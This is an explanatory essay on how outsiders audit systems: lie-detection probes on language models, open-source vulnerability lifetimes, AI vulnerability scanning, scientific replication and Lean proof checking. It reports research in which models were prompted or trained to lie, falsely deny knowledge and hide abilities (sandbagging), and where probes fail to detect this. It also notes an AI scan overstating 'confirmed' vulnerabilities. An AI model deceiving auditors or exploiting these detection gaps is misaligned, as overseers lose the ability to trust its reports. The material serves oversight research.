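For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models' replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of their lies and honest answers. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A wrong reply counts as a lie if the model gets the statement right when it isn't told to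 deceive. The probe reads the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
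| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probe did slightly worse with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Even the 0.90 depends on word probabilities, which count as grey-box access. The top row applies to an auditor with only a chat window. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access varied a lot between models. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.86) did about as well as 100 with one hidden layer (0.85). On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers reached only 0.88, while 100 with one hidden layer reached 0.98. A regulator's access rule based on tests of Mistral could therefore be badly wrong for Qwen.

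The top two rows probably understate what an outsider could do. The probe received a compressed count of the words in each question and reply and had no knowledge of geography, whereas an outsider could look up Bishkek and learn that it is a city. An outsider could also give the transcripts to a large language model, which Al Zami and colleagues describe as the strongest detector overall in the original Liars' Bench tests. Goyal and colleagues' largest probe had about 30,000 parameters per level of access, so their finding that computing power adds little doesn't apply to an auditor who uses a model with billions of parameters. Better methods could also raise the scores in the top rows more than those in the bottom rows, which are already close to 1.

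### Kinds of lie the probe had not met

All these scores are for the kind of lie that Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on. They also tested it, without retraining, on three other kinds from Liars' Bench. In two, a user with harmful intentions asks about a hazardous subject, and the model falsely denies knowing the answer in one and picks a wrong option in the other. In the third, the model claims a character trait opposite to the one it normally claims.

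With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On wrong options it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance.

More access sometimes lowered scores. Llama's score on wrong options rose from 0.41 with reply text to 0.57 with word probabilities, then fell to 0.49 with all the hidden layers. But full access raised Qwen's score on false denials from 0.63 to 0.87. More data also sometimes lowered scores. When the probe had access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. The score fell in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and rose in four.

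A plausible explanation is that the probe learned details specific to the lies it was trained on. The system prompt was part of the model's input but not the probe's, and the model's activations may carry traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe that detects the instruction would do very well in the table but fail on lies the model was not instructed to tell. If so, part of the hidden layer's advantage over extra transcripts came from traces of the instruction, and access would be worth fewer extra transcripts in a real audit.

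Wrong labels may account for some of the fall. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report labelling errors in the tests with harmful users, but they found a similar fall in their own experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. One widely used type of probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on lies that models told because of a prompt, and 0.75 on lies told by these trained models.

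A larger detector doesn't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to recognise their own lies, training them on half the types of lie in its collection. The models scored 0.95 on those types and only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, though they did poorly on lies that tell users what they want to hear.

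In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used lie detectors to decide which of a model's responses needed costly checking. When a detector's training data differed from the responses it had to judge, it could raise so many false alarms that it became too expensive to use.

Auditors could avoid the drop by training on the kind of lie they want to detect, but they would need labelled examples. For a new model that may be hiding its abilities, nobody has confirmed examples of it lying about them. The auditors would have to ask the model to lie and hope that its other lies produce similar internal activity.

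### Reading internals without understanding them

A probe can detect lies well without anyone knowing what it has picked up in the activations, or how the model came to lie.

Al Zami and colleagues examined this problem on the same four models. Flagging every reply that denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama's answers to harmful users, without looking inside the model. One of their detectors, which did read activations, flagged 88% of Llama's lies to these users, but also 95% of the honest denials. The probe in Goyal and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar weakness. With full access, its score for Qwen was 0.87 on all the replies in this test and 0.62 on those that denied knowledge.

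Al Zami and colleagues then tried starting from the hypothesis that a false denial differs from an honest one because the model can answer the question. They looked for a sign of this knowledge in the activations. They placed the same scripted denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a "knowledge direction".

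They tested the direction on false and honest denials with identical wording. It scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, above the range where nearly all random directions scored. On Qwen it was barely above that range, and on Gemma it was not, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. An ordinary trained probe did about as well on Llama (0.78). The false and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may have picked up some difference in subject.

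This is a step towards understanding, because the hypothesis specifies what the signal should be and a test could prove it wrong. But it doesn't explain how the model gets from knowing an answer to denying it. A signal that reveals a lie may also play little part in producing it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that being able to detect deception in a model's activations did not always mean being able to control it.

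Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows how much hidden layers help an auditor who trains a small classifier on them. It can't show how much an explanation of how a model lies would add, because nobody in the experiment had one. Researchers looking for such an explanation may need the deeper layers, even though each added 0.01 or less to the average score for lie detection. They would probably also need the weights, which Goyal and colleagues leave for future work.

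## How long flaws survive in open-source software

In the experiments, somebody always examined the paper or the model. Anyone may read open-source code, but nobody has to. Open-source projects also keep a public record of every change, so researchers can work out when a flaw entered the code and when somebody fixed it.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known claim about this kind of scrutiny: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His reasoning is that a flaw that baffles one reader will be obvious to another. If he is right, flaws in popular projects should not last long, and code that people have been reading for years should have few left.

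### From a flaw's arrival to its repair

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues measured how long flaws lasted in 11 popular projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and the OpenSSL encryption library. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, and matched each to the change that fixed it.

Programmers rarely record when a flaw was introduced, so the researchers estimated the date. They took the lines of code around each fix, looked up when those lines had last changed, and averaged the dates. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

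The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or about four years. In Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is built on, the average was about two years, and in OpenSSL it was about seven. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, on which the share of flaws still in the code after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the mean lifetime. With a mean of four years, the share left after ten years is *e*^(−2.5), or about 8%.

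| Mean lifetime | Roughly the figure for | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Chromium | 8% | 0.7% |
| 4 years | All flaws in the study | 29% | 8% |
| 7 years | OpenSSL | 49% | 24% |

The curve fits the data well up to nearly fourteen years. On such a curve, a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next year doesn't depend on its age. If the mean lifetime is four years, people fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think people may discover flaws in random order. If most flaws were obvious to the first few readers and the rest were very hard to see, the curve would drop steeply and then level off, but they found no sign of this.

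So flaws in popular software last for years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are shallow. The study covered only projects with at least 100 published vulnerabilities, so a project that nobody had examined could not qualify.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The averages include only flaws that somebody found. Suppose a program starts out with 100 flaws that will last ten years on average. After ten years, readers will have found about 63 of them. Anyone who studied those 63 would report a mean lifetime of about 4.2 years.

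Lifetimes are also getting longer. Across all 11 projects, the average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think programmers are more likely to be adding flaws about as fast as they fix them than to be reducing the number left. A falling number could also explain the rise, because the remaining flaws would be increasingly old, but then the proportion of young flaws should have shrunk. Instead, lifetimes kept their exponential distribution and lengthened across the whole range. In some projects, though, the average age of all code is rising faster than that of flawed code, which the researchers see as a hopeful sign that the oldest parts may be running out of flaws.

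Automated testing has not visibly shortened lifetimes either. Fuzzing, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied Linux's memory errors, the kind of flaw that fuzzers are best at finding. They did not see average lifetimes rise and then fall, as would be expected if fuzzing first turned up a batch of old flaws and then caught new ones soon after they arrived. One researcher reported batches of flaws in Linux's code for USB devices in 2017 and 2019, and a different team then found more with a new fuzzer. The figures may understate what fuzzing achieved, though. Developers have fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that one fuzzer found, most of which never entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

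### Does old code run out of flaws?

A given release of a program gains no new flaws, so discoveries should become rarer as people find and fix the old ones. Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for this decline in two open-source operating systems (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and two closed ones (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1), and found no clear sign of it in any of the four.

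Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. Suppose that attackers do damage *D* once a flaw is public, because many users are slow to install the fix. If attackers discover the flaw first, they also do damage *S* while they use it in secret. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker would find the flaw if the outsider who discovered it kept quiet. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

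*r*(*S* + *D*) > *D*

If *r* is 10%, the secret damage has to be more than nine times the public damage. *r* will be small if a program has so many flaws that years of searching don't noticeably reduce the number.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. The paper counted the flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 and singled out those already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of them. The paper used a statistical model to estimate that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the period, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

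In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020. Known flaws per line of code fell with almost every release of both OpenBSD and Firefox. But new code did not get steadily safer in either project, so the improvement came from repairing old code. The figures for the latest releases may be too low, because people had had less time to find flaws in them.

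These results make Raymond's second prediction look better than Rescorla's data did, at least for a project that works hard at security. But reports may fall because fewer flaws are left or because fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. In Shi and colleagues' data, people found few flaws in OpenBSD for a year and a half from late 2011, although the code still contained flaws that people reported later.

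### Who does the looking

Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, identified who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in Linux, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and Mozilla's products, including Firefox. Around 20% of the 2,193 reporters, who included both people and organisations, made around 80% of the reports. Productive reporters tended to specialise in particular types of flaw. Mozilla's most active reporters had stayed involved for a median of more than eight years.

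People reporting their first flaw accounted for a significant part of each year's total in all four projects. Still, most of the work of finding flaws depends on a fairly small group of specialists, and about half of all reports came from people who named an employer or other affiliation. A project can therefore have many users but few people looking for vulnerabilities.

More people working on the code doesn't necessarily make it safer. In an earlier study of Linux, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely as other files to contain a known vulnerability. Those developers were writing code, though, and Raymond's claim is mainly about reading it. Heavily edited files may also attract more people looking for flaws.

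Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's products and the web server Apache Tomcat, the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This would be expected if effort determines how quickly flaws are fixed, but a run of new reports could also bring in more people to fix them.

### Why counts of known flaws mislead

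If finding flaws depends on effort, the number of known flaws reflects how hard people have looked as well as the quality of the code. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox and 263 from 22 years of OpenBSD. Per line of code, Firefox had almost ten times as many. But far more people use Firefox, which gives attackers and researchers more reason to examine it, and Mozilla pays rewards for reported flaws. Firefox may well have had worse code, but in the first nine years of each project, flaws stayed in its code for an average of 549 days before they were fixed, compared with 1,227 days in OpenBSD.

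More than half of the OpenBSD flaws were missing from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so anyone who counted only its entries would have missed them.

These problems are worse when one side of a comparison is closed. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it in the next update without telling anyone, and Alexopoulos and colleagues note that this happens more often with proprietary software. The closed product then looks safer than an open one whose developers announce every repair. Rescorla's study of four operating systems is closer to a fair test because he checked whether discoveries declined within each one. The result was the same for the open and closed systems, but the samples were small (39 to 111 flaws each), and the result can't show which kind is safer.

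In 2006, *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* warned that the catalogue's data came from an "uncontrolled population" of researchers with different goals. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, suggested asking instead who had audited a program, how thoroughly, and how complicated its latest flaws were. If skilled auditors now find only intricate flaws, the easy ones have probably gone.

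### A new reader arrives

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company gave about 50 partners early access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code and a copy of the program to run, on a computer cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each read one file for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

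In OpenBSD, the model found a 27-year-old flaw, in code dating from 1998, that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was present for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and of the longer period that Shi and colleagues studied, but it appeared in neither count. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

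The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, its flaws lasted about three years on average, the second shortest of the 11 projects. The flaw the model found was in the code throughout that study, but it could not affect the average because nobody had discovered it.

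Anyone could have read the code containing the OpenBSD flaw at any time in the previous 27 years, and the developers had audited their code repeatedly. Access was the same in 2026, but a capable reader could now go through file after file for a modest price. Open code made the discovery possible, since Anthropic did not need OpenBSD's permission to start, and the effort people put into reading the code determined when the flaw was found.

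### The scan of curl

The result was different for curl, a data transfer tool whose code many people had already read. It runs on more than twenty billion devices and applications. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He didn't get access to the model, but someone who had it ran the scan and sent him the report.

The report listed five vulnerabilities that the AI itself had labeled "confirmed." After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low in severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real.

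Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it was much better than the other AI tools that had already scanned curl. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But he thinks all the modern AI tools are far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

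The scan is some evidence for Raymond's second prediction. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, and people had fuzzed it for years and paid for several audits before the AI tools arrived. A reader who comes after so many others should find fewer flaws in such a program than in one that AI tools have not yet scanned. But five reports from a single scan can't show that curl is nearly free of flaws, since a new reader may miss the same ones earlier readers missed. Security researchers sent in more suspected problems while Stenberg was drafting his account.

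### Reports and repairs

The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Of these, 6,202 were in open-source software, across more than 1,000 projects. Such totals include findings that nobody has checked. Anthropic calls all crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before any human review, "candidates".

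The number of flaws Anthropic has reported to the software's maintainers is smaller, because Anthropic or an outside security firm first tries to confirm each one. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. Both cover open-source flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
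|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers had checked these flaws, but the maintainers had not necessarily agreed with their findings. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger and found 245 entries marked as withdrawn.

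The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of those may have patches that Anthropic doesn't know about, and others were recent reports. Far fewer flaws are fixed than found, which Anthropic attributes to the human effort needed to check and repair them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

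Even a patch may not help users who don't know they need it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, by Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, examines 20,951 vulnerabilities that left some trace in a project's records before they appeared in the US government's public database. For 3,228 (15%), the gap was at least a year. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, the median time to a patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. Some developers had misjudged how serious the flaw was, and some projects no longer had active maintainers.

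### What cheap readers change

Publishing code lets outsiders examine it, but until recently skilled readers were scarce and concentrated on a few famous projects. If an AI can review a project for a few thousand dollars, someone can afford to examine obscure programs too. That makes publishing code more valuable, because a competent reader is more likely to examine it.

Attackers can use the same models, which weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone. That case depended on a low chance *r* that an attacker would find the same flaw, and *r* goes up if many people can run similar models on the same code. If *r* is 90%, publishing a flaw reduces the expected damage as long as the secret damage is more than a ninth of the public damage. Keeping code closed may also protect it less than before, since Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in programs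 without their original source code. Whether users end up safer depends on whether maintainers can repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and the backlog since May gives reason to doubt that they can.

For AI systems, these gains apply most directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that trains and tests it. They don't carry over directly to the model's weights. Stenberg says AI tools find flaws in curl partly by detecting where the code contradicts its comments or departs from the published rules for the protocols it implements. Weights have no comments or rules like these to check them against.

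Suspicions about code are also easier to check. Software can automatically detect many memory errors when a program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, and all were real. Investigators have no such check for sandbagging in a language model, and the UK team in the sandbagging game accused three models that were not sandbagging. Cheap AI labour can still help outsiders examine published weights, but mainly by running far more tests on the model, as the AuditBench agent did.

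## What later readers found in published science

A scientific paper usually shows outsiders less than open-source code does. It describes the work and gives summary figures, but the measurements often stay with the authors. The experts who referee the paper for a journal seldom see them either. People who later repeat the study or obtain the data can find what the referees missed.

### How refereeing became a guarantee

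In *Peer review* (2024), the historian Melinda Baldwin traces systematic review by outside experts to the nineteenth century, when journals became the main place to announce results and referees turned from advisers into gatekeepers. But scientists did not treat this review as central to their work until the late twentieth century, according to her *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"* (2018).

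By then, American scientists were defending their influence over government grants by arguing that expert review made science as a whole credible. Baldwin's *In Referees We Trust?* (2026) describes how this argument turned an optional process into a supposed guarantee of quality and trustworthiness. The argument was about who should make decisions, and it took hold before Godlee et al. counted how many planted errors reviewers miss.

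### Repeating the work

In the early 2010s the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated the studies in 100 psychology papers and got matching results only 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026). Nosek also worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments, and they reproduced fewer than half of the results.

A much larger project called SCORE published its results in April 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists three things that SCORE's 865 researchers examined. Reproducibility means the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Robustness means other reasonable analyses of those data agree with the result, and replicability means new data agree with it. Outsiders can test replicability even without the original data.

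For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's teams tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could and had their plans reviewed in advance. They found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Counted by paper, the figure was 49.3%.

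Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. After the psychology project reported its results in 2015, critics including the psychologist Daniel Gilbert objected that some replications had used different kinds of participants or changed the procedure. An effect might be real but depend on those details.

A replication can also miss a real effect by chance. A typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported, so if the reported sizes were right, few of the failures were due to chance. But published effects are often exaggerated. If the true effect was half the reported size, the same replication would detect it only about 64% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. Some of the 123 claims that failed to replicate may therefore be true but overstated.

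Replication resembles black-box testing of an AI model. Replicators don't need to know why an effect should occur, but when they fail to find it, they can't easily tell whether the original authors were unlucky, careless or dishonest.

### What the underlying data add

John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, came close to measuring how much more a reader finds with the data than with the paper alone. His 2020 paper, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. For 153 of them he had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. He looked for problems such as impossible values, copied blocks of numbers and wrong calculations, and counted them all as false data, whether or not the researchers knew about them.

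Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without. He judged 26% of the first group and 1% of the second to be "zombies", trials so badly compromised that a journal would have had to retract them.

This comparison exaggerates the value of the spreadsheets, because Carlisle did not request them at random. At first he asked only when a trial looked suspicious, for example because its authors had submitted false data before. In early 2019 the journal began asking for data with every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The trials with spreadsheets therefore probably contained more false data to begin with.

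A fairer comparison is between all trials submitted before the change and all those submitted after it, with or without a spreadsheet. One can also make this comparison within a single country.

| Comparison | Trials with spreadsheets | Trials found to have false data |
|---|---|---|
| All trials without a spreadsheet | 0% | 6 of 373 (2%) |
| All trials with a spreadsheet | 100% | 67 of 153 (44%) |
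| All trials before the change | 5% | 12 of 314 (4%) |
| All trials after the change | 65% | 61 of 212 (29%) |
| Chinese trials before the change | 17% | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Chinese trials after the change | 98% | 23 of 49 (47%) |

The Chinese trials come closest to a natural experiment, since almost all of the later ones had spreadsheets. Carlisle's detection rate for Chinese trials rose more than fivefold, compared with more than twentyfold in the first two rows. He found no false data in the 39 earlier Chinese trials without a spreadsheet. If those trials were like the later ones, about 18 of them contained false data. The real number may be lower, because none of the 39 had looked suspicious enough for him to ask for the data.

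Carlisle made all these judgements alone, knowing who had written each paper and where. He admits that he was less inclined to believe authors who had already submitted a zombie trial. He also missed things, and in one spreadsheet he didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

Analyzing the summary figures would not have made up for the missing spreadsheets. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups' average age or weight should differ only by chance, so averages that are too different or too alike are suspicious. Carlisle had used this test in 2012 on many trials by one researcher, and *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* reports that the resulting investigation led to 172 retractions. But the test is weak on a single trial. Of the 73 submitted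 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 would have passed it at the 1% probability threshold he considered.

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 of the later trials, using Carlisle's verdicts. All 35 of the worst had come with patient data. The team looked for warning signs in the papers themselves, such as the number of patients or the source of funding, but none reliably identified the bad trials.

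Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, 21 of them in other journals. *Anaesthesia* could reject a trial, but its duty of confidentiality to authors made it hard to warn editors at other journals. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company could be in a similar position.

These figures come from one journal, but *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a check of 374 trials already included in 18 reviews of evidence on pregnancy and childbirth. The checkers concluded that 95 (25%) were not trustworthy enough to include. Leaving them out changed the conclusions or implications of six reviews in important ways.

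### Data available on request

Many authors state that their data are "available on request". In 2022 Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak reported requesting data for 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share them. Only about 7% supplied any. Journals that require sharing have done better, but not by enough. Naudet and colleagues sought the data behind 37 trials in two such journals and obtained them for 17.

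*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data from 68 trials under review and received them for 59 (87%). Only 14 of the papers had mentioned that data were available. Bramley suggests that authors have more reason to satisfy a journal that is reviewing their work than a stranger who writes after publication. A regulator that can block a product has similar leverage over an AI company, while an independent researcher usually has none.

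The journal's request for data also led researchers on six trials to find errors in their own papers before anyone at the journal had pointed out a problem.

Editors can still act after publication if they are willing to retract a paper. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, reported on a psychology paper about the effects of generative AI, based on a survey of 1,923 adults. A researcher noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. The journal eventually retracted the paper because its author refused to show the editors the data.

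### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is different because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof.

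Carlisle complains that false trials often come to light years after publication. This error came to light in a day, but the manuscripts had the attention of a whole profession, and spotting a wrong sign doesn't require patient records. Three withdrawals out of 722 doesn't establish an error rate, because nobody could have checked every manuscript carefully in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects there are more errors.

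### Checking a proof without understanding it

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they use.

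A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, and Lean has had such a bug. But as Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, points out in *Lean* (2026), other programs can check the same proof, so nobody has to rely on a single kernel.

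People can verify a proof with proof-checking software, such as Lean, without knowing why the proof works. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a proof of his that he still slightly doubted. A team verified and simplified it using Lean, without fully understanding it.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second would take five months without sleep. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, describes running it on a machine with 96 processor cores. Whoever runs the check doesn't have to trust Anthropic or the model that wrote the proof.

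People do still have to read the statement. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A true statement that doesn't express the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it and a careless reader might think the intended theorem had been proved.

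Some statements take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena also reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript's main theorem is Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so the computer has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed that it had, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

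### Why claims about a model's conduct are harder

Gross and colleagues could prove things about their tiny networks partly because "outputs the largest of four numbers" has an exact meaning. To get the same kind of assurance that a language model "does not hide abilities in tests", someone would first have to give that phrase an exact meaning, which it now lacks.

Suppose an auditor tries to rule out password locks by showing that no string of up to 20 tokens, placed before the questions in a certain test, raises the model's score by more than five points. That claim is exact and covers passwords nobody has thought of. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ such strings, too many to try. A proof would have to work from the weights, which researchers have managed only for very small networks.

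The statement is also wrong. A string of 20 tokens could contain the answers to several questions, so an honest model that used them would fail. The auditor could exclude strings that give away answers, but would then need to define exactly what counts as giving away an answer. A hint can be in any language, or can remind the model of a method it would otherwise have overlooked. In the UK sandbagging game, even seemingly irrelevant prompts raised the scores of benign models. To tell a password from a hint, the auditor would have to define what it means for a model to have an ability it isn't using, which the original claim left vague.

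## Open systems that nobody examined

Surveys of open-source software and of submitted trials show how long flaws usually last and how many a careful reader finds, but they can't explain why a particular flaw stayed in plain view for months or years. The four cases below concern code, contributions to code, training data and test results, all of which were public before anyone reported the problem.

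| What was public | The flaw | Public from | Reported | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of OpenSSL, an encryption library | Heartbleed, a missing check that exposed servers' memory | March 2012 | April 2014 | 25 months |
| Releases of xz Utils, a set of compression tools | A backdoor that a contributor had added | February 2024 | March 2024 | About five weeks |
| LAION-5B, an image dataset | Links to child abuse images | March 2022 | December 2023 | 21 months |
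| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Tests that reject correct answers, and answers that models had already seen | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |

Cases like these prove that openness can fail, but not how often. Newspapers report a flaw that exposed passwords across the internet, but not a volunteer who read some code and found nothing wrong. The cases also leave out flaws that nobody has found or made public.

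### Heartbleed and the cost of reading code

In 2014 much of the internet relied on OpenSSL for encryption. Its heartbeat function lets two computers check that they are still connected. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) explains that the function's developer missed a bounds check, so OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. A sender could claim that a one-letter message was thousands of letters long. The server would then fill the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

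A competent programmer who read the Heartbleed code closely could have seen that the program accepted a length from a stranger without checking it. Examining ordinary code and understanding it are largely the same activity, so understanding would have caught Heartbleed sooner only through more reading, and few people were reading the code.

OpenSSL couldn't afford to pay people to review its code. Portside reported that the project had never had a security audit, and that only $2,000 of the previous year's donations came without conditions. Most of its foundation's money came from companies that wanted support or specific development work. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, the foundation's president, Steve Marquess, wanted money for half a dozen full-time employees but had only one. John Walsh, quoted by jones_supa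 in *Free Can Make You Bleed*, estimated that the total work on the project's 500,000 lines of code amounted to perhaps two full-time developers. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need more than a year of full-time work to read the whole program once.

Kamp's *Quality Software Costs Money* describes the attraction of free software as ready-to-run code with no licence payments. But that also means nobody charges users to have the code checked. Every company that ran OpenSSL had a reason to want a review, and each could hope that another would pay for it. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the project needed more people for the "tedious and unsung toil of code review", and that formal audits would be great but there was no money for them. In the week after the flaw became public, the project received about $9,000 in donations, mostly from individuals.

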